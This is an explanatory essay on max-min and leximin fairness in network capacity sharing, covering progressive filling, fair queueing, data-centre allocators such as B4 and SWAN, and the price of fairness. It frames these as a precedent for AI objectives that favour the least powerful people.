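# Max-min fair sharing in networks as a precedent for AI objectives that put the least powerful people first

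## What is max-min fairness, and how is it computed?

Max-min fairness is a rule for dividing a limited resource among users who together want more of it than there is. It makes the smallest share as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. Network engineers began applying it in the early 1980s to communication links, which can carry only a limited amount of data per second, and it remains one of the standard ways to share them.

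Some AI safety researchers have recently proposed a similar priority for AI systems, which would increase human power, roughly the number of different goals a person can attain, and give most weight to the people who have the least. The designers of an AI system designed to raise the least powerful person's power first might learn from networks, which have shared capacity this way for decades. Nobody seems to have published a full comparison, and the networking half is by far the better understood.

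*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes measuring a person's power by the effective number of goals within reach. Someone who can achieve any one of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power, so one attainable goal gives 0 bits, eight give 3, and each doubling adds a bit. A goal the person would reach only some of the time adds less than one they would always reach. The AI system doesn't need to guess which goal the person actually has. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), which adopts the measure, describes it as scoring a situation "one hypothetical goal at a time". Heitzig and Potham then combine everybody's power into one number that favours the least powerful, with a parameter that sets how strongly. As that parameter grows without limit, the ranking of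 outcomes approaches leximin, the general form of the network rule.

### Maximin, leximin and max-min fair allocations

An allocation is a list of how much each user gets, and the feasible set is all the allocations that the available resources permit. In a network, the users are flows, each a single stream of data between two endpoints, and one person may run many flows. If two flows share a link of capacity 10, then (5, 5), (9, 1) and (0, 0) are in the feasible set, but (6, 5) is not.

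The maximin rule makes the smallest share as large as the feasible set allows. It places no condition on the other shares, so it can waste capacity. Suppose Ann and Ben share a link of capacity 4 while Cleo has a link of capacity 6 to herself. Ann and Ben cannot both have more than 2, so the largest possible smallest share is 2. The allocations (2, 2, 2) and (2, 2, 6) both reach it and are equally good under maximin, although the first leaves four units of Cleo's link idle without benefiting anyone.

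Leximin is maximin applied repeatedly. *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* (Hartman, Aumann and colleagues, 2024) describes it as maximizing the smallest utility, "then the second-smallest, etc." Leximin compares two allocations by sorting each from smallest share to largest and picking the one with the larger share at the first place where they differ. It picks (2, 2, 6) over (2, 2, 2) because the third share is larger. *A Unified Framework for Max-Min and Min-Max Fairness with Applications* (Radunović and Le Boudec, 2006) points out that the result of maximin may not be Pareto optimal, meaning that somebody could still gain without anybody losing. The result of leximin is always Pareto optimal.

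Leximin makes no trade-offs, though. It ranks sorted shares of (2, 3, 3) above (2, 2, 6), although the total is 8 instead of 10. It also ranks (2, 2, 2) above (1.9, 100, 100). *Metrics for the Evaluation of Congestion Control Mechanisms* (Floyd, 2008), a guide from an internet research group, defines the network rule in the same step-by-step way and concludes that it "gives absolute priority to the smallest flows".

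An allocation is max-min fair when nobody can get more without reducing the share of someone who has the same amount or less. Formally, x is max-min fair if, for every feasible allocation y and every user s with yₛ > xₛ, there is a user t with yₜ < xₜ ≤ xₛ. In the example, (2, 2, 6) is max-min fair because Ann and Ben can each gain only if the other loses, and Cleo cannot gain at all. (2, 2, 2) is not, because Cleo could get more without anyone else getting less.

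Leximin ranks all allocations, while max-min fairness is a test that an allocation passes or fails. At most one allocation can pass. *Rate adaptation, Congestion Control and Fairness* (Le Boudec, 2021) gives a short proof. Suppose two different allocations x and y both pass, and name them so that somebody has more under y. Among the people who have more under y, choose the one with the smallest share under x and call that person i. Because x passes, i can have more under y only if some j, who had no more than i under x, has less under y, so yⱼ < xⱼ ≤ xᵢ. But j has more under x than under y, and y passes too, so some k has xₖ < yₖ ≤ yⱼ. Then k also has more under y and has a smaller share than i under x, which contradicts the choice of i.

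### When leximin and max-min fairness agree

Radunović and Le Boudec note that if a max-min fair allocation exists, it is also the only leximin allocation. But a feasible set can have a leximin allocation and no max-min fair one. For example, suppose the best feasible points for two users are (1, 2) and (3, 1), with nothing between them. Sorted, these are (1, 2) and (1, 3), so leximin picks (3, 1). That point is not max-min fair, because the second user could go from 1 to 2 and only the first user, who has 3, would lose. If the best points are instead (1, 3) and (3, 1), they tie under leximin, and neither is max-min fair.

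Radunović and Le Boudec built these sets by hand and know of no real network that produces them. This is because the feasible sets of networks are normally convex, meaning any blend of two feasible allocations is also feasible. A max-min fair allocation exists on every set that is convex and compact. Compact means, roughly, that the set includes its edges and does not extend to infinity.

Blending matters because it ensures that a leximin allocation is also max-min fair. Every compact set of feasible allocations has a leximin allocation x. If x were not max-min fair, some feasible y would give a user s more while taking only from people who have more than s. Convexity permits a very small step from x towards y. After that step, s has a little more, nobody at or below s's old level has lost anything, and the people who did lose are still above that level. The new allocation would then be better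 than x under leximin, which is impossible because x is the leximin allocation.

Blending breaks down when choices are all-or-nothing. If two people compete for one scholarship, the outcomes might be (1, 3) or (3, 1), and it may not be possible to split the scholarship. A coin toss gives each person 2 on average, but the loser still ends up with 1. Hartman and colleagues build on this idea with a method that finds a lottery whose expected shares are leximin. The method needs only a program that can maximize a total. If that program reaches the maximum only to within some factor, the lottery is approximately leximin by the same factor.

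The existence theorem also covers some non-convex sets. Applying a continuous, increasing function to each user's share in a convex, compact set can produce a set that is not convex. Radunović and Le Boudec prove that the new set still has a max-min fair allocation, even if the function differs between users. An engineer can therefore apply the rule to, say, the picture quality of video calls instead of their bandwidth.

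### Progressive filling

Max-min fairness entered networking through research on telephone calls. In an MIT thesis, *Voice Flow Control in Integrated Packet Networks*, Hayden (1981) looked for a way to let call quality fall gracefully and fairly as traffic on a shared network grew. One of the thesis's two algorithms was based on "a specific notion of fairness". Hayden warned that fairness and efficiency do not always coincide and thought the choice of a fairness criterion highly debatable. Dimitri Bertsekas and Robert Gallager drew on this thesis for the treatment of fair sharing in their textbook *Data Networks*, and later papers usually take the definition from the textbook.

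In their opening example, three flows share a link of capacity 1, and one of them continues over a second link, also of capacity 1, which it shares with a fourth flow. The natural split on the first link is a third each. The fourth flow should get two thirds, because limiting it to a third for the sake of equality would leave a third of the second link idle, and none of the first three flows could use it.

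Progressive filling, also known as water-filling, arrives at this answer mechanically:

1. Set every flow's share to zero.
2. Raise all shares together, at the same pace, until some link is full.
3. Freeze every flow that crosses a full link.
4. Go on raising the others together, and repeat from step 3 each time another link fills up, until no flow is left to raise.

Each round fills at least one more link, so the procedure cannot take more rounds than there are links.

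Le Boudec gives a full proof that this procedure ends in a max-min fair allocation. The proof uses the idea of a bottleneck. A link is a bottleneck for a flow if the link is full and no other flow on it has a larger share. An allocation is max-min fair exactly when every flow has a bottleneck.

An allocation is max-min fair exactly when every flow has a bottleneck, meaning a full link on its path where no other flow is larger. Suppose every flow has one. Raising any flow s then requires cutting another flow on its bottleneck, and that flow is no larger than s, so the allocation is max-min fair. Conversely, suppose some flow s has no bottleneck. Then each link on its path either has spare capacity or carries a flow larger than s. An engineer can raise s slightly by using the spare capacity and trimming only larger flows, so the allocation is not max-min fair.

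Progressive filling produces a max-min fair allocation because it gives every flow a bottleneck. A flow's rate stops rising only when a link on its path fills. Every other flow on that link stopped at the same time or earlier, so none has a larger share. The full link is therefore a bottleneck for the flow that has just stopped.

### One link, then two

In one example, four users share a link of capacity 20 and ask for 2, 4, 7 and 12. Their demands total 25, so at least one user must get less than they asked for. Each user's demand is another limit on their share, as if their traffic first had to pass through a private link of that size.

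| Round | Shares still rising reach | Who stops | Capacity left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | the first user, whose demand is met | 12 |
| 2 | 4 | the second user, whose demand is met | 6 |
| 3 | 7 | the third user, whose demand is met, and the fourth, because the link is full | 0 |

The shares are 2, 4, 7 and 7. Equal shares of 5 would have given the first two users a total of four units more than they asked for, and those units would have gone to waste while the other two users were short.

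By contrast, if packets on an unmanaged link queue in order of arrival, Le Boudec explains, every sender's traffic shrinks by about the same proportion. The four users would then get 1.6, 3.2, 5.6 and 9.6, which is 80% of what they asked for. If the fourth user sends at 100 instead of 12, that user gets about 17.7 and the first gets 0.35, whereas under progressive filling the shares stay at 2, 4, 7 and 7.

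With more than one link, fairness can reduce total throughput. Suppose link 1 has capacity 10 and link 2 has capacity 4. Flow a uses link 1, flow c uses link 2, and flow b uses both. All three rates rise together to 2, where b and c fill link 2 and stop rising. Flow a's rate keeps rising to 8, which fills link 1. The final allocation is a = 8, b = 2 and c = 2, for a total of 12.

Link 2 is the bottleneck for b and c, and link 1 is the bottleneck for a. Link 1 is also full, and b crosses it, but it is not b's bottleneck because a has a larger share there. Raising b's share would mean reducing c's, which is no larger.

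The largest possible total is 14, with a at 10, c at 4 and b at zero. Each unit given to b takes one unit from a and one from c, so the total is always 14 minus b's share. Le Boudec gives an example with more flows. Two links each have capacity 10, and one long flow crosses both, sharing the first link with one other flow and the second with nine. An equal split gives every flow 1 and leaves most of the first link unused. Progressive filling gives the other flow on the first link 9 and every remaining flow 1. The total is then 19, against a maximum of 20 when the long flow gets nothing. Le Boudec adds that max-min fairness in a sense ignores that the long flow uses more of the network than each of the nine flows with the same share.

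In the two-link example, adding capacity can unexpectedly reduce a flow's share. If the operator doubles link 2 from 4 to 8, all three flows rise to 4 before link 2 fills. Flows b and c freeze there, and a can climb only to 6 because b uses 4 units of link 1. The extra capacity is on a link that a does not use, yet a's share falls from 8 to 6. A user's departure can have the same effect. If c leaves the original network, b rises to 4 and a again ends at 6. The smallest share rises in both cases, but max-min fairness does not guarantee that an improvement somewhere in the network leaves everyone at least as well off.

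### Weights, several paths, and repeated optimization

An operator that does not want to treat all users alike can use the weighted form of the rule, which gives each flow a weight and compares shares after dividing them by the weights. In progressive filling, a flow with weight 2 rises twice as fast as a flow with weight 1. In Radunović and Le Boudec's simplest example, two flows with weights 1 and 2 share one link of capacity c and get c/3 and 2c/3. In the example with four users, doubling the fourth user's weight changes the shares from 2, 4, 7 and 7 to 2, 4, about 4.7 and about 9.3. The two small users still get everything they asked for, so the fourth user's gain comes entirely from the third user's share. *Solving Max-Min Fair Resource Allocations Quickly on Large Graphs* (Namyar, Arzani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a company that might use weights to divide its network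 between its search service and advertising.

Progressive filling works when each flow has one fixed path, but it can fail when senders may split their traffic, because it raises the rates on all paths equally without accounting for each sender's total. In an example from Radunović and Le Boudec, every link has capacity 1. Sender 1 can reach the destination directly or through a relay, while sender 2 has to use the relay, and both relayed routes share the last link. Progressive filling raises the rates on all three paths together until the shared link fills, when each path carries ½. The direct path then continues to 1, so sender 1 ends up with 1½ and sender 2 with ½. If sender 1 used only the direct path and left the relay to sender 2, each would get 1.

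The general remedy, Max-min Programming, works directly on the feasible set instead of using the picture of rising water. It first finds the largest number T such that every user can have at least T. It then finds the users who cannot get more than T while the others keep at least T, and fixes them at T. It repeats both steps for the remaining users, for at most as many rounds as there are users. Suppose the first of two flows can take at most 7, the second at most 3, and the two together at most 8. Round one gives T = 3 and fixes the second flow. Round two gives T = 5, so the answer is (5, 3).

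Radunović and Le Boudec also prove that progressive filling, the simpler method, is enough when the feasible allocations satisfy free disposal. This means that lowering any one user's share in a feasible allocation, without going below some floor, always gives another feasible allocation. Under this condition, progressive filling and Max-min Programming agree at every step.

Free disposal fails when the allocations must together meet a minimum requirement. In one example, two servers must together send a client at least 7 units of data, and the second server can send at most 3. The aim is the mirror image of max-min fairness, which is to make the busiest server's load as small as possible. The solution is for the first server to send 4 units and the second to send 3. A procedure that keeps the loads equal cannot find it, because each load would have to be at least 3.5, more than the second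 server can send. Max-min Programming finds it in one round.

However, the general method still returns a result when the feasible set has no max-min fair allocation, and that result can be bad. For the set with best points (1, 3) and (3, 1), it returns (1, 1). Radunović and Le Boudec advise checking that a max-min fair allocation exists before using the method on a new kind of problem.

Max-min Programming is also slow. For a problem with linear constraints, it has to solve a linear program, a full optimization problem, in each round, while progressive filling needs only one pass over the constraints. Namyar and colleagues, most of whom worked at Microsoft, found that existing solvers took tens of minutes to hours on networks with hundreds of routers and millions of flows. Microsoft's network gets a new allocation every five minutes. On a five-hour trace of its traffic, a solver that needed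 ten minutes instead of five lost 20 to 60% on the team's measure of fairness and 10 to 30% of efficiency, because it was dividing capacity according to demands that had already changed.

A single optimization problem can replace the sequence of problems. If t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on are the shares sorted from smallest to largest, the problem is to maximize t₁ + εt₂ + ε²t₃ + …, where ε is a small number. If ε is small enough, no gain to a larger share can make up for a loss to a smaller one, and the solution is exactly the max-min fair allocation. In practice, the weights shrink too fast for a computer to handle. With ε at 0.01, the ninth share has a weight of 10⁻¹⁶, which is about the size of the rounding error in ordinary computer arithmetic.

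Microsoft's Azure cloud computes max-min fair rates approximately. Its allocator divides the possible rates into bins, each wider than the last by a fixed ratio, and fills the lower bins first. It was 2.4 times as fast on average as the allocator it replaced. It guarantees each demand a rate within a chosen factor of the exact fair rate, above or below. SWAN, an older Microsoft allocator that had been in production for years, makes the same guarantee with a factor of 2, so a demand whose exact fair share is 4 may get anything from 2 to 8.

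## Where is max-min sharing in use, and how strictly is it applied?

Progressive filling, as described so far, needs one computer that knows every link and every flow. In the 1980s, router designers found they could approximate this result without a central computer by having each router serve its senders in turn. Later systems that divide capacity between data centres went back to using a central computer, and added weights and priority classes that move the outcome far from plain leximin.

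### Fair queueing in routers

A router holds incoming packets (small blocks of data) until the outgoing link is free. The simplest policy is to send them in order of arrival, which favours heavy senders. Nagle's *On Packet Switches With Infinite Storage* (1985) pointed out that each computer therefore does best by sending more, and that when they all do, total throughput falls. It can fall to zero even if the routers have unlimited memory. Every packet has a limited lifetime, after which routers discard it. Under lasting overload, the queue grows until packets reach the front with one unit of lifetime left, and the next router discards them.

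Nagle compared this to the overgrazing of common land and proposed changing the rules to reward good behaviour. Under his proposal, the router keeps a separate queue for each sending computer and takes one packet from each queue in turn, skipping any that are empty. A computer that floods the router only lengthens its own queue, so each computer does best by keeping exactly one packet waiting.

Taking turns leads to max-min shares because the turns that small users don't need pass to everybody else. In the earlier example, four users ask for 2, 4, 7 and 12 on a link of capacity 20. The first user's queue is often empty, so the router skips it and gets to the others sooner. If all packets are the same size, the users end up with 2, 4, 7 and 7, as under progressive filling, even though the router is never told how much each user asked for.

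Packets vary in size, though, so a sender with long packets gets more than its share under Nagle's scheme. Demers, Keshav and Shenker (1989), in *Analysis and Simulation of a Fair Queueing Algorithm*, fixed this by imagining an ideal router that sends one bit from every non-empty queue in each round. A packet of P bits that starts in round S finishes in round F = S + P. It starts when the previous packet from the same sender finishes, or on arrival if that sender's queue is empty. Real routers can't work bit by bit, but they can calculate F for each packet as it arrives and always send the packet with the smallest F next. The amount each sender has sent then stays within one maximum-size packet of the ideal.

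If one sender uses packets of 1,000 bits and another uses packets of 250, and both always have more to send, alternating between them packet by packet gives the first sender 80% of the link. Under the new rule, the first sender's packets finish in rounds 1,000, 2,000 and so on, and the second's finish in rounds 250, 500, 750, 1,000 and so on. The router therefore sends four short packets for every long one, so each sender gets half the link.

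Demers and colleagues simulated how fair queueing protects against a misbehaving sender. A file transfer and an interactive session shared a router with a source that ignored all congestion signals and sent at twice the speed of the outgoing link. When the router served packets in order of arrival, that source essentially shut out the other two. Under fair queueing, the other two got their fair shares. The misbehaving source got much less than its share, because the router counted its dropped packets toward that share.

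Fair queueing could not make up for poorly designed senders. In a test with six file transfers and two interactive sessions on an overloaded link, combining it with an older method of controlling sending rates left useful throughput 12% below the optimum, because the senders could not slow down enough to avoid losing packets.

Nagle warned that fair routers do not by themselves make a whole network fair. But Demers and colleagues cite Hahne's proof that strict turn-taking at every router gives max-min fair shares across the network if each sender always has data to send and is allowed to keep enough of it in transit. This is partly because such a sender builds up a standing queue at some router, where the link is always busy and no other flow gets more turns. That link is the flow's bottleneck, and max-min fairness requires every flow to have one. Demers and colleagues believed the same was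 true of their own algorithm but could not prove it.

The argument no longer holds when a sender can use several paths. *Achieving High Utilization with Software-Driven WAN* (Hong, Kandula and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with three services and links of capacity 1. One service has two routes and shares each of them with one of the other services. An even split on every link gives that service ½ on each route, for a total of 1, while the other two get ½ each. A split that is fair across the network gives all three ⅔. No single router can compute that split, because none has information about both routes.

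With equal weights on a single link, fair queueing is max-min fairness to within a packet. Demers and colleagues also described a weighted version, in which the router gives some conversations more bits per round than others. This was easy to add to the algorithm, but they thought the "truly vexing problem" was the politics of deciding who gets the larger weights.

### Traffic between data centres

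Companies such as Google and Microsoft own private long-distance networks that join their data centres, and each company decides how to share the capacity of its own network. The links are expensive, but operators typically ran them at 30 to 40% of capacity to leave room for failures. *B4* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2013) describes Google's network of that name, which then joined 16 sites. Google used a central program to set how much traffic went where, which let it run many of B4's links at nearly 100% of capacity and average 70% across all of them.

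The program's stated objective is a max-min fair allocation, but it uses the weighted form of the rule, in which administrators set a weight for each application.

In an example from Jain and colleagues, two groups of traffic leave the same site. The first contains applications with weights 10 and 1 and needs 20 gigabits per second. The second contains one application with weight 0.5 and needs 10. When the first link fills up, the first group has 10 gigabits and the second has 0.45, which the program treats as equal given their weights. The program then moves the remaining traffic to longer routes, and the first group ends with all 20 gigabits and the second with 5. If the two groups had equal weights, the same links could have carried 15 for the first group and all 10 for the second.

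The program also approximates max-min sharing, because an exact solution was too slow. Google's engineers instead wrote a procedure that fills each group's preferred route first and moves on to the next when a link is full. It took 0.3 seconds on average and ran 25 times as fast as the exact method, while being similarly fair and using at least 99% as much bandwidth.

A companion system enforces limits on individual services. *BwE* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2015) states the system's objective in almost the same words as the definition of leximin, but the system applies it to weighted shares and within strict priority levels. "Guaranteed" traffic gets everything approved for it before "Best-Effort" traffic gets anything.

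One of their configurations shows how far an allocation can depart from leximin on bandwidth. Service 1 has no guaranteed bandwidth, service 2 is guaranteed 10 gigabits per second, and both want more than 10. On a link of 10 gigabits per second, service 2 gets all of it and service 1 gets nothing, whereas leximin would give each 5. On a link of 25, service 2 first gets its guaranteed 10. The two services then divide the other 15 in the ratio 2 to 1 in favour of service 1, whose weight at this level is twice as large. Service 1 ends up with 10 and service 2 with 15, whereas leximin would give each 12.5.

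Weights can also change with the amount already received. Kumar and colleagues describe a user who might have a weight of 10 for the first gigabit, 1 for the second and 0.1 for everything after that. This partly restores the aim of leximin, since it favours users while they have little, but the operator chooses which users get such a schedule and where the weights change.

Google chose max-min fairness for practical reasons. Kumar and colleagues compared it with proportional fairness, a softer rule, and found max-min "more practical because it provides better isolation", meaning that the capacity one service gets depends little on how the others behave. They do not give concern for the worst-off service as a reason. Nagle also wanted protection from badly behaved neighbours, as did Demers and colleagues.

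Microsoft's SWAN allocates capacity to one class of traffic at a time. Interactive traffic, which users are waiting for, comes first, followed by elastic traffic, such as copying an update to another data centre within a few minutes, and then background traffic, such as bulk copying. Background traffic can therefore end up with nothing. Max-min fairness applies only among services in the same class.

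Even there, the sharing is approximate. SWAN raises the maximum permitted rate in steps, doubling it each time. With typical settings, the first step allows 10 to 20 megabits per second, the next allows 20 to 40, and ten steps reach 10 gigabits. A flow that cannot reach the top of a step stays at the rate it has. Within each step, the program maximizes total traffic, so two flows with equal claims can get different rates, though the doubling limits the unfairness. In simulations based on two real networks, SWAN carried 60% more traffic than the existing method and came within 2% of an optimal one. Most of that gain comes from central coordination and better routes, so it is weak evidence about the merits of max-min fairness itself.

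In 2013, Hong and colleagues reported that SWAN's allocation took less than a second for all traffic classes together. The problems later outgrew the method. Namyar and colleagues tested SWAN and an exact solver on a network with about 200 nodes and found that both missed the five-minute deadline for nearly half of the traffic trace, often taking two or three times as long. *Decouple and Decompose* (Xu, Yu and Yan, 2024) describes the same trend across cloud systems, where allocation problems have outgrown the commercial solvers that operators commonly use.

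Soroush, the set of allocators that Namyar and colleagues built in response, includes the binning method that Azure adopted. According to USC Viterbi's *Student Builds an 'Angel' to Lift Up Microsoft's Wide-Area Network* (2024), it runs in Microsoft's OneWAN, one of the largest networks in the world. Another allocator in the set fixes progressive filling for senders with several paths. It treats each path as a separate flow, runs progressive filling with weights, and then shifts each sender's weight towards the paths where that sender got more bandwidth.

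In the earlier relay example, sender 1 starts with a weight of ½ on each of its two paths, so sender 2, which has only the relay, gets ⅔ of the shared link in the first round. Sender 1 did better on the direct path, so its weight on the relay drops to ¼, and sender 2 gets ⅘. In the next two rounds, sender 2 gets 6/7 and then 8/9, approaching the fair result of 1 each.

This allocator doesn't solve an optimization problem. Under heavy load, it ran about 21 times as fast as SWAN on average, and its shares usually settled within five to ten rounds. However, it has no worst-case guarantee of fairness. Namyar and colleagues prove only that if its shares settle, the result belongs to a small set of allocations that includes the max-min fair one.

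Some operators accept less fairness to carry more traffic as well as to save time. *A practical algorithm for balancing the max-min fairness and throughput objectives*, by Danna, Mandal and Singh, describes a method developed at Google that lets the operator limit how far each sender may fall below its max-min fair share when raising throughput. The operator decides how closely to follow max-min fairness.

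### Computing clusters and language-model servers

A computing cluster is a group of machines that runs jobs for many users. Jobs need both processors and memory, in different proportions, so there is no single quantity to equalize. Dominant resource fairness instead applies max-min fairness to the largest fraction each user takes of any one resource.

Suppose a cluster has 60 processors and 120 gigabytes of memory. Each of Ann's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 gigabytes, and each of Ben's needs 2 processors and 1 gigabyte. Each of Ann's tasks therefore takes 1/30 of the memory, and each of Ben's takes 1/30 of the processors, so the rule gives them equal numbers of tasks. At 20 tasks each, all 60 processors are in use. Ann has two thirds of the memory and Ben has two thirds of the processors. If each had received half of the cluster, they could have run only 15 tasks each.

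The rule applies leximin to these largest fractions. It equalizes what people hold, but two users with equal fractions can get very different amounts of work done. If tasks are large, the shares are only approximately equal, since a cluster cannot run a fraction of a task.

Clusters with different kinds of processor raise a further problem, because the same job may run much faster on one machine than another. Namyar and colleagues include a factor for how quickly each job progresses on each server, so that the allocator can equalize progress instead of hardware. When they tested Soroush against Gavel, an existing scheduler for such clusters, one of their allocators matched the exact version of Gavel on fairness and efficiency and was about 100 times as fast. Clusters with thousands of jobs need that speed for the same reason networks do.

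Servers that run language models have a problem similar to a router's, because many customers send requests to the same processors and one customer can flood the queue. Fair queueing does not carry over directly. A router needs to know a packet's length to calculate when that packet would finish, but nobody knows how long a model's answer will be until the model has written it.

The virtual token counter, a research design from 2024, counts the tokens (pieces of text) that the model reads and writes for each customer as it works. It can give written tokens more weight because they take more computation to produce. When there is room for another request, the server takes one from the waiting customer with the lowest count. When a customer returns after a quiet spell, the server raises their count to at least the lowest among those waiting, so nobody can save up unused turns. Fair queueing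 also prevents this, because a packet that arrives at an empty queue starts in the current round.

As in fair queueing, small customers get what they ask for and the others divide the rest. The shares are less exact from moment to moment because the server normally finishes a request once it has started, so a single long answer can put one customer well ahead for a while. The counter measures only tokens, so a customer's place in the queue doesn't depend on how urgent the answer is or how much it is worth to them.

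### What the deployed systems have in common

The systems in production divide something narrow and easy to measure. A gigabit per second is the same for every sender, and when one flow gives up capacity on a link, another can use it immediately. If the operator cares about something else, such as the importance of a service, someone has to enter it by hand as a weight or priority class.

The operator also has authority over the resource, and usually over its users. Google controls the applications and servers on its private network as well as the links. Its enforcement program runs on the sending machines and caps their sending rates. It caps only about a tenth of the flows, but these carry at least 94% of the traffic. Administrators can override a faulty sharing policy from one place. Fair queueing needs less authority because it works without the senders' cooperation, but someone still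 has to own and configure the router.

Google's system estimates each group's needs by taking its peak use over the last two minutes and adding 10%, because Kumar and colleagues found their users' own estimates "wildly inaccurate". It also sets a minimum, so that small flows can grow quickly.

Finally, all of these systems recompute shares often. A fair-queueing router makes a new decision after each packet. Google's sending machines report their use every five seconds, and the global calculation runs every ten seconds. B4's route planner ran about 540 times a day in late 2012, including once after every change in the network's layout, and SWAN recomputes every five minutes. A mistaken share usually lasts seconds or minutes. When Google's enforcement system fails, the machines keep their last allocations for several minutes. In most cases, the limits then disappear and ordinary congestion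 control takes over.

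## How much total output can max-min fairness cost?

In the earlier example with links of capacity 10 and 4, the max-min fair allocation carried 12 units and the network could have carried 14. *The Price of Fairness* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2011) introduced a standard way to measure this gap. The price of fairness is the largest possible total minus the fair total, divided by the largest possible total. Here it is 2/14, or about 14%. A price of 0 means that the fair allocation loses no output, and a price close to 1 means that it loses nearly all of it.

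### The worst case for n users

Bertsimas and colleagues consider a decision maker who knows what everybody wants, controls all the resources and divides them among n users. Each total is the sum of the users' utilities, meaning whatever each user gets out of the allocation. On a network, a user's utility can be their data rate.

Their main theorem assumes that the set of achievable utilities is convex and compact, as it normally is in networks, and that every user would get the same maximum utility if served alone. With n users, the price of max-min fairness is then at most 1 − 4n/(n+1)². The price of proportional fairness, a softer rule that picks the allocation with the largest sum of the logarithms of utilities, is at most 1 − (2√n − 1)/n.

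In *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*, Cao, Ding and Granot (2023) confirmed that the max-min bound is exact for every n. The bound for proportional fairness is exact only when n is a square number, and they found slightly lower exact values for all other n.

| Users | Largest loss, max-min | Largest loss, proportional (2011 bound) | Largest loss, proportional (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.1% | 8.6% | 6.7% |
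| 5 | 44.4% | 30.6% | 30.0% |
| 100 | 96.1% | 81.0% | 81.0% |

If two users each have a maximum of 1, they could take turns and get 1/2 each, so the fair total is at least 1. No total can exceed 2. These bounds alone would allow a loss of 50%, but the real limit is much lower because a fair total of 1 and a highest possible total of 2 cannot occur in the same problem.

To see why, let φ be the highest level that all n users can reach at once. Because the users can take turns, φ is at least 1/n. The fair allocation gives everyone at least φ, so its total is at least nφ.

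To bound the largest total, we can use convexity to give each user a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, so that the weighted sum of utilities is at most φ in every feasible allocation. No weight exceeds φ, since each user can reach a utility of 1 alone. Under this limit, the total would be largest if the decision maker served the users with the smallest weights in full until the weighted sum reached φ. The remaining users' weights add up to 1 − φ, and each is at most φ, so there are at least 1/φ − 1 of them. The total is therefore at most n + 1 − 1/φ.

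If φ is 1/n, this limit is 1, the same as the fair total, so nothing is lost. Nothing is lost if φ is 1 either, because everyone can have their maximum at once. The worst value in between is φ = 2/(n+1). The fair total can then be as low as 2n/(n+1), which is always less than 2, while the largest total can be (n+1)/2, which grows with n.

The bound rises because a larger group can contain more users who each take a lot of resources to serve. Max-min fairness has to bring all of them up to the common level, which falls as more of them draw on the same resources. There are also more users who take few resources to serve and whom the decision maker could have served in full.

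### A network that reaches the bound

Bertsimas and colleagues show that an ordinary-looking network can lose this much. Three links of capacity 1 are connected in a row. Three short flows each use a different link, and two long flows cross all three links, so every link carries three flows. Under progressive filling, all five flows rise together to 1/3, at which point every link is full.

Max-min fairness gives a total of 5/3. An operator maximizing the total would cut off both long flows and give each short flow a whole link, for a total of 3. The loss is 4/9, or 44.4%, which is exactly the theorem's limit for five users. Each unit given to a long flow takes one unit from each of the three short flows.

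The general version has k links, k short flows and k − 1 long flows. Each flow gets 1/k, for a total just under 2, while the largest possible total is k. With ten links and 19 flows, the network carries 1.9 units when it could carry 10, a loss of 81%.

Proportional fairness gives the long flows less than max-min fairness does. With three links, each short flow gets 3/5 and each long flow gets 1/5, so the total is 2.2, about 27% below the maximum. The smallest share falls from 1/3 under max-min fairness to 1/5.

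Bertsimas and colleagues call their examples "by no means pathological", though this one needs almost as many long flows as links, all crossing the whole row. In *Fair sharing of resources in a supply network with constraints*, Carvalho, Buzna and colleagues (2011) modelled the fair division of capacity in transport and supply networks and found large losses in other layouts. When the paths had as many intersections as possible and the source was far from the destination, fair sharing cut throughput by at least 50% from its maximum. They also warned designers that a fair distribution can be very uneven.

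### When the theorem's conditions fail

Max-min fairness can lose almost all of the total utility with only two users if the set of possible utilities is not convex. Bertsimas and colleagues describe a decision maker who can give all the resources to one person, give them all to the other, or split them. Whoever gets everything has a utility of 1 and the other has 0, while a split gives each a tiny utility ε. Max-min fairness leads to the split because ε is more than 0, so the total is 2ε instead of 1. With ε at 0.01, the loss is 98%. Proportional fairness, which maximizes the sum of the logarithms of the utilities, leads to the same choice and the same loss.

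The theorem applies again if the decision maker can toss a coin, as with the scholarship in the earlier example. Each person then expects ½, the expected total is 1, and the price of fairness is zero, though the loser still gets nothing. Bertsimas and colleagues point out that non-convex sets can also arise in radio networks whose transmitters interfere strongly with one another.

The condition of equal maximums matters too. When users' maximums differ, Bertsimas and colleagues apply max-min fairness to each user's utility as a fraction of that user's own maximum, whereas the network rule from the earlier sections compares the amounts themselves.

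The two versions can lose very different shares of the total. Suppose Ann and Ben share one hour on a machine, and an hour is worth 9 units to Ann and 1 unit to Ben. The largest possible total is 9, with Ann using the whole hour. Under equal fractions, each gets half an hour, which is worth 4.5 units to Ann and 0.5 to Ben, and the loss is 44%. Under equal amounts, Ann gets 6 minutes and Ben gets 54, so each has 0.9 units, and the loss is 80%. If the hour were worth 99 units to Ann, equal fractions would still lose only about half of the total, but equal amounts would lose 98%.

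Even with fractions, unequal maximums raise the possible loss. The 2011 bound becomes 1 − 4n/(n+1)² × (average maximum ÷ largest maximum). For ten users, it is 67% if their maximums are equal and 96% if one user's maximum is 100 and the others' are 1. Cao and colleagues found tighter bounds for such cases. The loss can be greatest when one user has a very large maximum and the others have very small ones.

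Whether fractions are legitimate depends on what the numbers mean. Cao and colleagues explain that if utilities only describe each person's own preferences, rescaling them changes nothing, so the analyst may set every maximum to 1. But some quantities have the same meaning for everyone, such as years of life gained from a transplant, minutes of delay or money, and rescaling these would discard information. Human power in Heitzig and Potham's sense seems to be such a quantity, because Heitzig and Potham measure everyone's power in bits. The 11.1% limit for two people would then apply only if both could reach the same maximum.

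### When fairness costs little or nothing

On a single link, max-min fairness doesn't reduce throughput, because any way of filling a link of capacity 20 carries 20 units. If a unit is worth the same to every user, max-min fairness doesn't reduce total value either, however many users there are.

Some feasible sets with more complicated limits have the same property. In the earlier example, two flows can take at most 7 and 3, and at most 8 together. The fair allocation is (5, 3), which adds up to 8, as does every other allocation that wastes nothing, including the lopsided (7, 1). Mathematicians call this kind of set a polymatroid. Its only limits are caps on what each group of users can take together, and adding a user to a group never raises the cap by more than adding the same user to part of that group.

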